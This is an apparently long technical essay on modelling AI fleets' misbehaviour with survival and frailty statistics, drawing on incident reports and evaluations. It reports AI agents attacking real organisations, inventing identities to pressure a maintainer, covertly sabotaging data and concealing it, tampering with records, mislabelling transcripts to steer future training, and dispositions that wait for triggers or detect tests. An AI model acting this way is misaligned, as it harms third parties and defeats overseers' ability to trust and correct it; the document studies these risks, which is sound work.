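The hazard *h*(*t*) is the rate at which a copy first misbehaves at time *t*, given that it has been clean until then. With a hazard of 0.0001 per day, a clean copy has about one chance in 10,000 of misbehaving within the next day. Adding up the hazard over a period gives the cumulative hazard,

Λ = ∫₀ᵗ *h*(*u*) d*u*.

Survival, the probability that the copy does not misbehave during the period, is e^(−Λ). If we divide the period into short steps of length δ, the copy gets through each step without misbehaving with probability 1 − *h*δ, and the product of these probabilities approaches e^(−Λ) as the steps get shorter. When *h* is 0.0001 per day for 100 days, Λ is 0.01 and survival is 99.0%. A small Λ nearly equals the probability of misbehaviour, but Λ is not itself a probability and can exceed 1.

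### One multiplier for every copy

People of the same age face different risks of death. In *The impact of heterogeneity in individual frailty on the dynamics of mortality*, Vaupel, Manton and Stallard (1979) developed life tables for populations whose members differ in frailty, an unobserved multiplier on the hazard, or death rate. A person with a frailty of 2 has twice the standard death rate at every age. Each person in their work has a separate frailty. In *Model for Association in Bivariate Life Tables*, Clayton (1978) modelled the association between relatives' survival times to study how chronic diseases run in families. A shared frailty model expresses such an association by giving everyone in a group the same multiplier. The standard introduction is *A tutorial on frailty models* (Balan and Putter, 2020).

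Copies of an AI model share a frailty, *Z*, which lies in their weights. Training draws *Z* once, and every copy then has the hazard *Z* × *h*(*t*), where *h*(*t*) is a baseline common to all the models that training might have produced. The mean of *Z* is set at 1 because doubling *Z* and halving *h* would leave the hazard unchanged. Given *Z*, the copies misbehave independently, so the probability that none of *n* copies has misbehaved by time *t* is e^(−*Zn*Λ), where Λ is the integral of *h* from 0 to *t*.

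An evaluator who doesn't know *Z* has to average this over its possible values. The usual choice is a gamma distribution, which with mean 1 and variance *v* has the density

*f*(*z*) = *z*^(1/*v* − 1) e^(−*z*/*v*) / [*v*^(1/*v*) Γ(1/*v*)],

where Γ is the gamma function, which extends factorials to fractions. Multiplying by e^(−*zn*Λ) only changes the exponential factor, from e^(−*z*/*v*) to e^(−*z*(1/*v* + *n*Λ)). The area under *z*^(*a* − 1) e^(−*bz*) is Γ(*a*)/*b*^*a*. With *a* = 1/*v* and *b* = 1/*v* + *n*Λ, the gamma functions cancel and leave

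P(all *n* clean) = (1 + *vn*Λ)^(−1/*v*).

*Modeling unobserved heterogeneity in multistate event history data* gives the same formula for the members of a cluster and cites its closed form as one reason researchers often choose the gamma distribution. As *v* approaches 0, the formula approaches e^(−*n*Λ), the value for independent copies with a known hazard.

For 1,000 copies with Λ = 0.01 and *v* = 10, *vn*Λ is 100 and the probability of no misbehaviour is 101^(−0.1), or about 0.63. With a known hazard it is e^(−10), or about 0.00005. The probabilities differ this much because all the copies share one *Z*. If each copy drew its own *Z* from the same gamma distribution, the probability would be (1 + *v*Λ)^(−*n*/*v*) = 1.1^(−100), or about 0.00007.

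The beta-binomial example also gave 0.63 for 1,000 episodes, because the two models use almost the same distribution to describe an evaluator's uncertainty about the weights, one to model counts and the other to model times. A copy's probability of misbehaving during the period is roughly θ = *Z*Λ, which here has a gamma distribution with shape 0.1 and mean 0.01. The Beta(0.1, 9.9) distribution has the same mean, and its density has the same factor θ^(−0.9). Its other factor, (1 − θ)^8.9, is close to the gamma's e^(−10θ) for small θ.

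The times show the dependence between copies more clearly than the counts do. *Time to Death and Associated Factors among Tuberculosis Patients*, which applies a shared gamma frailty to patients, gives Kendall's τ for any two members of a cluster as *v*/(*v* + 2), or 0.83 here. Suppose a company trains two models separately and runs copies A and B of each until all four have misbehaved. With a τ of 0.83, there is about a 92% chance that the model whose copy A misbehaves earlier is also the one whose copy B misbehaves earlier. Yet the intraclass correlation between whether one copy misbehaves in the first 100 days and whether another does is only about 0.09, because about 99% of copies have not misbehaved by then and their outcomes give little information about *Z*.

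### Why the fleet's hazard falls

If all *n* copies stay clean, the posterior for *Z* is another gamma distribution, with the exponential factor e^(−*z*(1/*v* + *n*Λ)) from the derivation. Its mean is

1/(1 + *vn*Λ),

which is 1/101 in the example. The evaluator multiplies the fleet's baseline hazard, *nh*(*t*), by this expected frailty. The table assumes a baseline of 0.0001 per copy per day, so Λ reaches 0.01 on day 100.

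| Clean days so far | Probability of getting this far | Expected frailty | Estimated fleet hazard per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 1 | 0.1 |
| 1 | 93% | 1/2 | 0.05 |
| 10 | 79% | 1/11 | 0.009 |
| 100 | 63% | 1/101 | 0.001 |
| 1,000 | 50% | 1/1,001 | 0.0001 |

Every copy's true hazard stays at *Z* × 0.0001 on each of these days. The estimated hazard falls because weights with a high *Z* would probably have caused an incident by now.

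Demographers see the same curve in human populations, where it has a different cause. Balan and Putter explain that the hazard observed in a population is an average over those still alive. The frailest people tend to die first, which leaves a hardier group. In *The Deviant Dynamics of Death in Heterogeneous Populations*, Vaupel and Yashin show that a cohort's death rate declines with age even if each individual's rate is constant. Their formula for the mean frailty of survivors, 1/(1 + *v*Λ), has no *n* because one person's survival is no evidence about another's frailty.

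The estimated hazard for a fleet can fall even if no copy has misbehaved. A copy started on day 100 has the same low expected hazard as one that has run since day 0, because they have the same weights. An operator therefore shouldn't take the fall as a sign that copies become less likely to misbehave the longer they run.

One incident undoes much of the fall. If *d* copies have misbehaved and ΣΛ is the cumulative hazard summed over all copies, the expected frailty is

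(1 + *vd*)/(1 + *v*ΣΛ).

The first incident therefore multiplies the expected frailty by 1 + *v*, or 11, whenever it occurs. On day 100, it would raise the estimated fleet hazard from 0.001 to about 0.011 per day. A second incident soon afterwards would nearly double the hazard.

### How much belief lies near zero

The hundredfold fall depends on a prior that takes nearly harmless models seriously. A gamma distribution with variance 10 puts about 53% of its probability on values of *Z* below 0.01. Other distributions with the same mean and variance lead to quite different conclusions from the same 100 clean days:

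| Distribution of *Z* (mean 1, variance 10) | All 1,000 copies clean for 100 days | Expected frailty afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 9.1% chance of 11, otherwise 0 | 91% | practically 0 |
| Gamma | 63% | 0.0099 |
| 7.5% chance of 12.1, otherwise 0.1 | 34% | 0.1 |
| Log-normal | 20% | 0.075 |
| 2.4% chance of 21, otherwise 0.5 | 0.7% | 0.5 |

In the two-group rows, the clean period almost rules out the bad group, so the expected frailty levels off at the better group's value. If good training still leaves half the average hazard, the estimate cannot fall below one half, however long the clean record. The gamma distribution has no such minimum, so its estimate keeps falling, roughly in inverse proportion to the time observed.

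Vaupel and Yashin tabulated the effect for human cohorts. When the frailty variance is 2 and 5% of the cohort is still alive, the death rate of a standard individual is 400 times that of the surviving cohort if frailty is gamma-distributed, 99 times if it follows a Weibull distribution, and less than 8 times if it is log-normal. So if a developer reports that three months without misbehaviour have cut the risk a hundredfold, that figure depends mostly on the shape of the prior near zero. Data from one model cannot determine that shape or the variance *v*.

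### Clocks and retired copies

Time in the formulas can mean calendar days, tokens or steps, and the choice matters when copies work at different speeds. If each step carries the same small risk, a copy that takes 10,000 steps a day accumulates a hundred times as much hazard per day as one that takes 100, so it would be wrong to count each as one copy-day of exposure. Faster chips would also raise the hazard per day while leaving the hazard per step unchanged.

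The evaluator can measure time in steps for misbehaviour that can occur at any action, or in days for misbehaviour that depends on events outside the copy. If copies have run for different lengths of time, the sum of their cumulative hazards, ΣΛ, replaces *n*Λ in the formulas, because multiplying the survival probabilities adds the exponents.

The sum also accounts for copies that stop running before they misbehave. Statisticians call their records right-censored, meaning that the first misbehaviour, if any, would have come after observation ended. Suppose the operator retires half of the 1,000 copies on day 50 for lack of work and the rest stay clean to day 100. ΣΛ is then 500 × 0.005 + 500 × 0.01 = 7.5, and the expected frailty is 1/76. Excluding the retired copies would raise it to 1/51, because their 50 clean days would be ignored. Treating them as clean for all 100 days would lower it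 to 1/101 by counting 50 days when they weren't running.

This works only if retirement carries no hidden information about misbehaviour. If staff retire every copy whose drafts look worrying, shortly before it would have misbehaved, the fleet can show no misbehaviour even when *Z* is large. *Estimands and doubly robust estimation for cluster-randomized trials with survival outcomes* (2025) models dropout from medical trials with a second cluster-level frailty, in addition to the one for the event. The equivalent for a fleet would be a shared multiplier on every copy's hazard of retirement. It may be simpler to record why each copy was retired and count retirement on suspicion as an event. Stopping the whole fleet after the first incident does not cause this bias, because the decision depends only on what the operator has already recorded.

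### A disposition that waits

If each model's hazard is a common baseline times a single multiplier, the hazards of any two models are proportional, so a model with twice another's hazard on one day has twice its hazard every day. This doesn't fit a model that behaves well until a certain date, or until it gains access to something valuable, because its hazard is zero at first and high afterwards.

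A clean record before the date makes such a model more probable. Suppose there is a 1% prior probability that the weights make every copy misbehave on day 200 and never before, and a 99% probability that the gamma model applies. After 100 clean days, the probability that every copy will misbehave on day 200 is 0.01/(0.01 + 0.99 × 0.63), or 1.6%. If the fleet is still clean at the start of day 200, that probability is 1.7%, and the expected number of misbehaving copies that day is about 17, compared with 0.0005 under the gamma model alone.

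For a model that waits for an opportunity, measuring exposure in opportunities instead of copy-days may restore proportional hazards. If only three copies have ever held the password to a payment system, the fleet's exposure is three opportunities, even if it has run for thousands of copy-days. A model that waits for a date is harder to deal with. Testers can set a copy's clock forward, but that helps only if the copy doesn't recognise the test.

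### Shared frailty and simultaneous failure

Shared frailty makes copies alike in how often they misbehave, but it doesn't synchronise them, because their times to first misbehaviour are independent given *Z*. If training produced weights with *Z* = 11, the fleet of 1,000 would initially have about 1.1 first misbehaviours a day, at irregular intervals, and about 104 copies would have misbehaved by day 100. In Vesely's reliability model, by contrast, a single shock can disable several components at once.

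This affects how useful an emergency stop is. Suppose stopping the fleet takes an hour. Under the gamma model, if the first incident occurs minutes after launch, the chance that a second copy misbehaves within that hour is about 4%. If the first incident occurs after 100 days without any, the chance is about one in 2,200. If a common shock caused the first incident, the other copies may have misbehaved already.

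A burst of incidents within minutes therefore suggests more than a constant multiplier on the hazard. Many copies may have read the same corrupted file, or one copy may have influenced others. A disposition to wait before misbehaving also produces a burst, because every copy's hazard rises steeply at the same time, even though the copies remain independent given the weights.

### Survival models of AI agents' failures

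Researchers began to fit survival models to AI agents in 2025, mainly to failures of competence or consistency. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed that an agent has a constant hazard of failing as a task goes on, because a task is a series of steps, any of which could end the attempt. Time is measured by how long a human would need for the task. The agent's half-life is the task length at which it succeeds in half of its attempts. The data came from METR, which tests what AI agents can do.

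Later fits appeared to show that the hazard declines during a task. Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, reports that Hamilton and then Ord himself reached this result in 2026, but argues that the curve of success against task length can't establish it. As with the falling fleet hazard, if tasks of equal length differ in difficulty, the average hazard falls with length even when each task has a constant hazard.

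Zhao gives each task a frailty *Z* and sets the chance of success at e^(−*Z*(*t*/*s*)^*k*), where *t* is the human time and *s* is a scale. The hazard rises during a task if *k* is above 1 and falls if *k* is below 1. Repeated runs of a task share its *Z*, so two runs both succeed with probability e^(−2*Z*(*t*/*s*)^*k*). This is also the chance that one run succeeds on a task with the same *Z* and length 2^(1/*k*) × *t*. If the hazard is constant (*k* = 1), two runs of a one-hour task are as likely to both succeed as one run of a two-hour task is to succeed.

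In two releases of METR's data, with 41,629 and 24,008 runs, this method found no model whose 95% interval indicated a falling hazard. For the five most capable models in the earlier release, runs from different batches suggested a rising hazard. But this interpretation assumes, among other things, that a long task is like a short task continued for longer. The same result could mean that a task's difficulty for the agent grows faster than the time a human needs to complete it.

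Zhao also checked whether runs launched together agreed more often than runs launched apart, as they might if they shared a faulty server. The excess correlation in the later release was −0.04 (interval −0.18 to 0.09), but the test had little power to detect a modest effect.

Zhao fits a separate model to each agent, with a frailty term for each task. An agent's runs on the same task share that term, but nothing links its runs on different tasks. A multiplier common to all of an agent's runs would be absorbed into the scale *s*.

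Bogdanov, Manakina and Lung (2026), in *Evaluation of Multi-Turn Consistency in LLM Agents*, adapted the marshmallow test, in which a child can eat one sweet now or wait for two. They ran eight models 84,540 times in all. About 6% of runs ended at the first step, and the risk of ending was low after that. The shape of the hazard differed between models. It was nearly flat for GPT-4o mini and Claude 3 Haiku, had an early spike for Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, and had two peaks for Llama 3.1 8B. Eating the marshmallow was allowed, so it hardly counts as misbehaviour. But if hazards of misbehaviour vary in shape like this, a single *Z* on a common baseline is too simple even without any deliberate waiting.

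The proportional hazards assumption also failed in *Time-To-Inconsistency* (Li, Krishnan and Padman, 2025). Li and colleagues challenged correct answers from nine models up to eight times, over 36,951 turns in total, and recorded the first wrong answer. An abrupt change of topic between prompts sharply raised the hazard, while a large accumulated change appeared to protect against failure. They suggest that the models adapt. Selection could produce the same pattern, because conversations that have withstood large changes are likely to be the less frail ones. Their survival models have no frailty term, so they cannot separate the two explanations.

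Both studies include the AI model's identity as a fixed covariate, which gives each AI model a coefficient shared by all its copies. Because covariates multiply the hazard in a Cox model, this shared coefficient acts as an estimate of log *Z* for an AI model already tested. An operator would need a distribution over these coefficients as a prior for the next AI model, but neither study fits one.

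## Contexts and personas between weights and chance

A single multiplier for the whole fleet applies equally to every task, but a copy given an impossible task may be far more likely to misbehave than one formatting a table. Failures can cluster because copies share a model, because they share a task, or because one conversation went wrong early on. To separate these causes, a mixture model needs a level for contexts and personas between the shared weights and the random variation in each draw.

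### Weights, context and their interaction

Let *p* be the probability that a copy misbehaves in an episode, given its weights and its context. A hierarchical model builds *p* from four terms:

log[*p*/(1 − *p*)] = μ + *U* + *V* + *W*.

The left side is the logarithm of the odds, or logit, and μ is now a baseline on that scale instead of a mean rate. *U* depends only on the weights, so it is the same in every episode of the fleet. *V* depends only on the context and shifts the odds for any model that training might have produced. *W* is the interaction, the part specific to one model in one context. Sampling then produces misbehaviour in the episode with probability *p*. For a given set of weights, *p* as a function of the context is the disposition *d*(*c*).

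Adding terms to the logit keeps *p* between 0 and 1, and raising the logit by 2.3 multiplies the odds by about ten. Statisticians usually draw *U*, *V* and *W* from normal distributions with mean zero, whose variances measure how much each term matters.

Anthropic found variation at each of these levels when it investigated the incidents in which Claude models broke into other organisations' systems. In a simulated exercise modelled on one of these incidents, Claude Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1. All three models faced the same exercise, so the difference must come from the weights, through *U* or *W*.

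Anthropic also edited transcripts of the incidents and reran the models from chosen points, changing the context but not the weights. Claude Opus 4.7 went ahead significantly less often when there were hints that the attack was unauthorised. Mythos 5 hardly responded to clearer signs that its targets were real, and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Chance also affected the outcome. An internal research model had originally stopped its attack when it realised that the systems were real, but it carried on in most reruns.

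### What two episodes share

Suppose a sound model has odds of 1 to 1,000 of misbehaving in an ordinary context, so μ is −6.9. Training has a 10% chance of producing a flawed model, whose odds are ten times higher. One context in ten puts the copy under pressure, for instance with an impossible deadline, and this also multiplies the odds by ten. When a flawed model is under pressure, the interaction multiplies the odds by a third factor of ten.

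| | Ordinary context (90%) | Context with pressure (10%) | Misbehaviour rate θ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sound model (90%) | 0.1% | 1.0% | 0.19% |
| Flawed model (10%) | 1.0% | 50% | 5.9% |

The marginal probability of misbehaviour, *r*, is 0.76%. If two episodes share only their weights, each draws its own context, and the correlation between their outcomes is, as before, the variance of θ divided by *r*(1 − *r*). If they share the context as well, they have the same *p*, and the correlation is the variance of *p* divided by *r*(1 − *r*). The second correlation can't be smaller than the first, because θ is an average of *p* over contexts, and averaging can't increase the variance.

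| Shared by the two episodes | Correlation | Probability that one fails, given that the other did |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 0.76% |
| Weights | 0.04 | 4.6% |
| Weights and context | 0.33 | 33% |

Most of the correlation in the last row comes from the interaction. Without it, a flawed model under pressure would fail 9% of the time instead of 50%, and the correlation between two episodes with the same weights and context would drop to 0.03.

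Statistical software often reports such correlations on the logit scale, where sampling noise is assigned a variance of 3.29. For rare events, these figures can be much larger than the correlations between actual outcomes. The logit-normal distribution with *s* = 1.85, used as an alternative to the beta curve, has a correlation of 0.51 on the logit scale but only 0.09 between actual outcomes.

### When many copies get the same prompt

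An operator who knows that the model is flawed still has to know how the work is divided. If the fleet runs 1,000 episodes in unrelated contexts, about 59 fail, with a standard deviation of 7. If it runs ten batches of 100 copies, and every copy in a batch gets the same prompt and files, the expected number is still 59. But the variance is now

*n*θ(1 − θ) × [1 + (*b* − 1)ρ_c],

where *b* is the size of a batch and ρ_c is the correlation that a shared context produces when the weights are known. Here ρ_c is 0.39, so the standard deviation rises to 47. With probability 35%, none of the ten prompts puts the copies under pressure, and about ten episodes fail. With probability 39%, exactly one does, and half of its batch fails along with a few copies elsewhere.

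Voting is a poor defence in such a workload. If five copies of the flawed model decide by majority and fail independently at the average rate of 5.9%, the majority is bad about 0.2% of the time. If all five get the same prompt, the majority is bad 5% of the time, because a prompt with pressure produces a bad majority half the time. Rewording the prompt for each copy would help only if the pressure came from the wording rather than the task.

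One of the four incidents that Anthropic investigated shows the same clustering. In four separate runs of one evaluation, Opus 4.7 attacked the same real company, whose name resembled the fictional target's. Anthropic found no coordination between instances in any of the incidents. The four runs are good evidence about what Opus 4.7 does in that evaluation, but they count as little more than one observation for estimating how often it would do something similar elsewhere.

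### One model in several scenarios

Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, measured how often different models misbehave in the same simulated situations. In one scenario, an agent at an AI company runs an experiment it has objected to, and may secretly sabotage it. In another, the agent works on the laptop of a company founder who wants to hide a $35,000 payment to himself, and a run counts if the agent tampers with the records. In a third, the agent's employer publishes a misleading safety result, and a run counts if the agent sends confidential information outside the company without permission. The table shows how many runs out of 20 counted as misbehaviour for six of the models.

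| Model | Covert sabotage | Tampering with records | Unauthorised disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 11 | 6 | 1 |
| DeepSeek V4 | 0 | 20 | 1 |
| Grok 4.3 | 0 | 19 | 0 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0 | 13 | 0 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Gemini sabotages far more often than DeepSeek but tampers far less often. If models differed only in *U*, they would rank in the same order in every scenario, apart from chance. The interaction between model and scenario is therefore large, and a model's record in one scenario poorly predicts its record in another.

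Part of this interaction may come from the search for failures, since Lynch and colleagues developed the sabotage scenario mainly against Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5. With 20 runs, sampling uncertainty is also large. The 95% interval for Gemini's sabotage rate runs from 34% to 74%, and a model with no failures could still have a rate of 16%. The runs of a scenario also don't share exactly the same context, because an AI auditor improvises the users and the tool results.

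A cleaner experiment changed only one sentence of the prompt. AI judges read 18 transcripts in which a model had refused an order, and labelled whether it had followed its operator's instructions. The correct label was always "non-compliant". When the prompt stated that transcripts with this label would discourage similar behaviour in future models, Claude Mythos Preview gave the wrong label in 85.6% of 90 calls. When the prompt stated this about the label "compliant" instead, the rate was 16.7%, so the odds of a wrong label differed by a factor of about 30. For Claude Opus 4.8, the rates were 74.4% and 3.3%, a factor of about 85.

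The effect also depended on the model. With the sentence that led Mythos Preview to mislabel 85.6% of calls, GPT-5.5 mislabelled 11.1% and Gemini 3.1 Pro 1.1%. The transcripts concerned AI welfare and surveillance, on which Claude models often take a moral stand, so other models might react as strongly to other subjects. Because the 90 calls repeat only 18 transcripts, they provide less evidence than 90 separate trials would.

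### Personas as a hidden class

Some variation lasts longer than one sampled token but no longer than one conversation. In the persona model described earlier, a conversation starts well or badly by chance and then stays that way. Statisticians would call the persona a latent class, a category not directly observed that determines the probabilities of what follows.

A less extreme version lets both personas err. Suppose that 1% of conversations begin with a bad persona, which misbehaves in half of its tasks, and that the good persona misbehaves in one task in 1,000. As before, each task counts as an episode. A random task then fails with probability 0.6%. If the first task fails, the probability of the bad persona rises to

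(0.01 × 0.5) / (0.01 × 0.5 + 0.99 × 0.001) ≈ 83%,

and the next task in the conversation fails with probability 42%. For somebody who knows the disposition, a new conversation still starts at 0.6%.

This affects how an evaluator should divide 1,000 tasks among conversations. With one task in each of 1,000 conversations, the evaluator has a 99% chance of seeing the bad persona fail at least once. With ten tasks in each of 100 conversations, the chance is only 63%, because the evaluator draws 100 personas instead of 1,000. But short conversations can't show how long a persona lasts. If a bad persona has a 10% chance of giving way to the good one after each task, it has a 59% chance of lasting five more tasks, and results on two tasks are less correlated the further apart the tasks are.

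The persona selection model, a hypothesis that Marks and colleagues set out in 2026, gives a reason to expect such classes. Under this hypothesis, a language model learns from human writing to play many characters, and later training selects and refines one of them, the assistant. The weights would then determine how likely each character is in a given context. The hypothesis could also explain emergent misalignment, in which further training on a narrow fault, such as writing insecure code, leads a model to misbehave in some unrelated conversations too. This training might make a bad character more likely in every context, which would change *U*. Or it might slightly raise the failure rate of every answer, in which case failures wouldn't cluster by conversation.

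The transcripts of Lynch and colleagues contain evidence for and against persistence. In one run of the sabotage scenario, Gemini 3.1 Pro replaced the experiment's data with zeros, left this out of its report and admitted it only under direct questioning, as a persistent persona would. In one run of the fraud scenario, however, GPT-5.5 sent investors the founder's misleading notice, found stronger evidence of fraud and later warned them not to rely on the notice. A class drawn once at the start couldn't explain that reversal unless the changing context also affected the model's behaviour.

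A persona can also come from files. In the sabotage scenario, the agent reads its own earlier objections in the team's messages and takes up the role they describe. If an operator gave the same message history to 100 copies, all would start from that role. The persona would be part of their shared context, and sampling each copy separately would do little to make them differ.

### Nineteen actions in ten runs

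In July 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, had seven models search for hidden data on two simulated computer networks. It had deliberately allowed internet access and switched off the developers' filters against cyberattacks. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) lists 19 unsanctioned actions aimed at real people and organisations. In the most serious sequence, an agent tried to insert malicious code into a public software project and invented several identities to press a maintainer to accept it, but the maintainer refused.

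All 19 actions occurred in 10 of the 122 runs. If actions happened independently at one constant rate, the number per run would follow a Poisson distribution with a mean of 19/122, or 0.156. Each run would then have a 1 − e^(−0.156), or 14.4%, chance of at least one action, so about 18 runs would have one. The chance that 19 actions scattered at random would fall in 10 or fewer runs is less than one in ten million.

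AISI attributes 17 of the actions to Mythos 5 and two, both in one run, to GPT-5.6 Sol. This difference between the models explains part of the clustering.

| | Runs | Actions | Runs with an action | Expected at a constant rate per model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 43 | 17 | 9 | 14.0 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 2 | 1 | 1.9 |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| All | 122 | 19 | 10 | 16.0 |

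Giving each model its own rate lowers the expected number of runs with at least one action only from 17.6 to 16.0. The rest of the gap comes from variation within models, mostly within Mythos 5, whose 17 actions fell in nine of its 43 runs. If those actions were spread at random among the runs, the chance of their falling in nine or fewer would be about 1 in 3,000. Multiplying each run's rate by a frailty, a random factor drawn from a gamma distribution with mean 1 and variance of about 4, would bring the expected number for Mythos 5 to about nine.

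A smooth distribution of frailties may still be the wrong model. AISI attributes the actions primarily to a single sustained line of activity by one agent. A reader's comment under Schneier's *More Incidents of AIs Going Rogue in Cybersecurity Challenges* (2026), which draws on AISI's technical report, counts seven actions in one Mythos 5 run. If that count is right, the other 42 runs had ten actions, spread over eight runs, and a Poisson distribution predicts 8.9 runs with at least one action. The other runs then show little sign of clustering, although removing the most extreme run after seeing the data always makes the rest look more regular.

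The actions in that run were steps in one plan. The agent researched the maintainers, created false accounts and used them to support its code, and each step gave it a reason for the next. Counting the steps as separate trials would exaggerate the evidence. When each episode counts as one trial, Mythos 5 misbehaved in 9 of 43 runs, or 21%, and GPT-5.6 Sol in 1 of 35, or 3%. If the two models had the same rate and their runs were independent, a difference this large would occur about 2% of the time.

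In a number of runs, AISI had misconfigured the prompt, so the agent wrongly believed that no solution existed within the rules. If Mythos 5 received more of these prompts than GPT-5.6 Sol did, some of the difference between the two models comes from the context rather than the weights. The faulty prompts can't explain all the misbehaviour, because in some runs the agent misbehaved even with the instructions it needed.

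It is also doubtful that runs are independent. One agent left public messages offering to collaborate with others on the same challenge, and later agents found and reused its accounts and files. An agent that finds such material has a different context because of what another copy did, so the runs aren't independent even given the weights and the original prompts.

### Triggers and the average rate

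A triggered model is an extreme case of interaction because its *p* is practically zero in almost every context and close to 1 in a few. A mixture with a small probability that a context contains a trigger describes this pattern better than a normal distribution for *W*, which fits badly because it spreads the effect of contexts smoothly.

Suppose that one context in 100,000 contains a trigger that always makes a model misbehave. The model's misbehaviour rate θ is 0.001%, the same as that of a random-error model that fails with probability 0.001% in every context. Each model has a 99% chance of passing a test with 1,000 random contexts, and each would fail about ten times in a million unrelated episodes. But if one customer's nightly job contains the trigger and starts 5,000 copies, the triggered model fails 5,000 times that night, while the random-error model has about a 5% chance of failing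 at least once.

The average rate of misbehaviour is how often triggers occur multiplied by how reliably they work, so it can be tiny even when a trigger works every time. A new customer or file format can suddenly make a rare trigger common.

Repeating the same contexts doesn't help find triggers. With a budget of 10,000 runs, an evaluator who tries 10,000 different contexts has a 9.5% chance of finding the trigger, while one who runs 100 contexts 100 times each has a 0.1% chance. For the random-error model, the two plans work equally well.

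Anthropic's audits before release did not reveal behaviour as severe as that in its incidents. Its tests had never included a cybersecurity exercise with mixed signals about whether it was real and no intended solution within its scope. They now include one, but the company expects that other gaps remain.

### Forecasting from near misses

Tests with no failures can still contain information about rare contexts if some contexts came closer to failure than others. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong et al., 2025) defines the elicitation probability of a query as the probability that a sampled answer to it shows a given behaviour. For an episode with one query and one answer, this is *d*(*c*). Two queries with elicitation probabilities of one in a thousand and one in a billion may both produce a refusal every time an evaluator tries them.

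In practice, sampling can't measure a probability as low as one in a billion. In most of their experiments, Jones and colleagues therefore chose a specific harmful answer and computed its probability from the model's probability for each token. This takes one pass through the model, but leaves out other ways to express the same content.

They forecast three quantities for *n* queries in deployment. The worst-query risk is the largest elicitation probability among them. The behaviour frequency is the share of queries whose elicitation probability exceeds a set threshold. The aggregate risk is the probability of at least one bad answer when the model answers each query once,

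1 − (1 − *p*₁) × (1 − *p*₂) × … × (1 − *p*ₙ).

Aggregate risk can be high even when no single query is dangerous. If each of 100,000 queries has a one in 100,000 chance of eliciting misbehaviour, the chance that at least one does is 63%. Worst-query risk matters more when many copies get the same prompt, because that prompt might be the worst one.

The method, which they call Gumbel-tail, starts by converting the elicitation probability *p* of every test query into a score,

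ψ = −log(−log *p*),

which rises with *p* but spreads out the tiny values. Let *S*(ψ) be the share of queries with a score above ψ. For the ten highest scores in the test, the evaluator fits a straight line,

log *S*(ψ) = *a*ψ + *b*,

where *a* is negative because fewer queries have higher scores. The score that only one query in *n* exceeds is the point where *S* equals 1/*n*, so it is −(log *n* + *b*)/*a*. Reversing the conversion, *p* = e^(−e^(−ψ)), gives the elicitation probability to expect from the worst of *n* queries.

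For example, suppose one test query in 100 has an elicitation probability above 10⁻⁶ and one in 1,000 has one above 10⁻⁴. The exponent shrinks in size by a third, from −6 to −4, when the number of queries grows tenfold. If a straight line through the scores is extended, the exponent shrinks by another third with each further tenfold increase. The forecast is therefore about 0.2% for the worst of 10,000 queries and 1.7% for the worst of 100,000, although no test query had a probability near either figure.

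Extreme value theory gives some support for the straight line. Under fairly general conditions, the largest of many independent draws follows one of three types of distribution, and the tail of one type, the Gumbel, has this shape. Jones and colleagues suggest that elicitation scores belong to the Gumbel type by analogy with the scaling laws of training, which relate the logarithm of a model's error to the logarithm of computing power. This argument motivates the straight line but doesn't prove it, so the case for the method depends on how accurate its forecasts are.

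To test those, Jones and colleagues had an AI model write 100,000 queries for each of 19 dangerous chemical or biological substances. They used 100 to 1,000 of them as the test set and forecast the results for larger sets, most often of 10,000 to 90,000. They compared the method with a simpler one that fits a log-normal distribution to −log *p* for all the test queries instead of only the top ten. In the table, an error of 1 means a forecast was wrong by a factor of ten.

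| Forecast | Average error, Gumbel-tail | Average error, log-normal |
|---|---|---|
| Worst-query risk, dangerous instructions | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| Behaviour frequency, dangerous instructions | 0.8 | 3.7 |
| Aggregate risk, dangerous instructions | 1.3 | 2.5 |
| Behaviour frequency, misaligned choices | 1.05 | 4.1 |

Forecasts of the worst-query risk were within a factor of ten of the truth 72% of the time. In the more favourable case, with 900 test queries and 90,000 in deployment, 86% of the misuse forecasts were that close. The average error was still large, at 1.7 orders of magnitude. If this average covers the same forecasts as the 72%, the other 28% must have been wrong by a factor of more than 1,000 on average. The log-normal method underestimated the risk in 72% of cases. The Gumbel-tail method did so in only 34%, so it tends to overestimate the risk.

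The bottom row of the table concerns contexts more directly. Jones and colleagues wrote multiple-choice questions in which a model could choose to gain power, avoid shutdown or copy its weights elsewhere. They asked these questions under system prompts drawn from a pool of 100,000, each giving the model a job and a personality. They then forecast how many prompts would make the model prefer the misaligned answer, using only test sets in which no prompt had done so. They acknowledge that choosing an answer from a list is a weak proxy for what a model does in open-ended work.

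All these forecasts assume that test queries and deployment queries come from the same distribution. In the experiments, the method extrapolates to up to 1,000 times as many queries as were tested, but it doesn't extrapolate from one kind of query to another. Deployment queries can change as attackers adapt to the model and users find new uses for it. Jones and colleagues suggest drawing test queries from past use or a small trial release, though this doesn't protect against later changes. A model that recognises tests breaks the assumption even if the users' tasks stay the same.

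The method also treats the queries as separate draws. If the worst of 10,000 prompts has an elicitation probability of 0.2%, as forecast, and an operator sends it to 1,000 copies, the probability of at least one bad answer is nearly 90%. An estimate that counts the prompt only once can therefore be far too low even when the forecast for that prompt is right.

Above all, the straight line works only if some queries come close to eliciting the behaviour. If a model's elicitation probability rises gradually from harmless queries to dangerous ones, the ten highest scores show how fast it rises. But a triggered model may have the same negligible probability in every context without the trigger, even those that differ from it by one word. Its highest scores then reflect variation among harmless contexts, and the line through them does not predict the jump in probability when the trigger appears.

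## Copies that influence one another

A trigger can come from another copy as well as from a user. When one copy writes a file or message that a second copy later reads, that text becomes part of the second copy's context. The weights still determine *d*(*c*), the second copy's probability of misbehaviour in context *c*, but *c* now depends on what the first copy did, so the two episodes aren't independent even given the weights.

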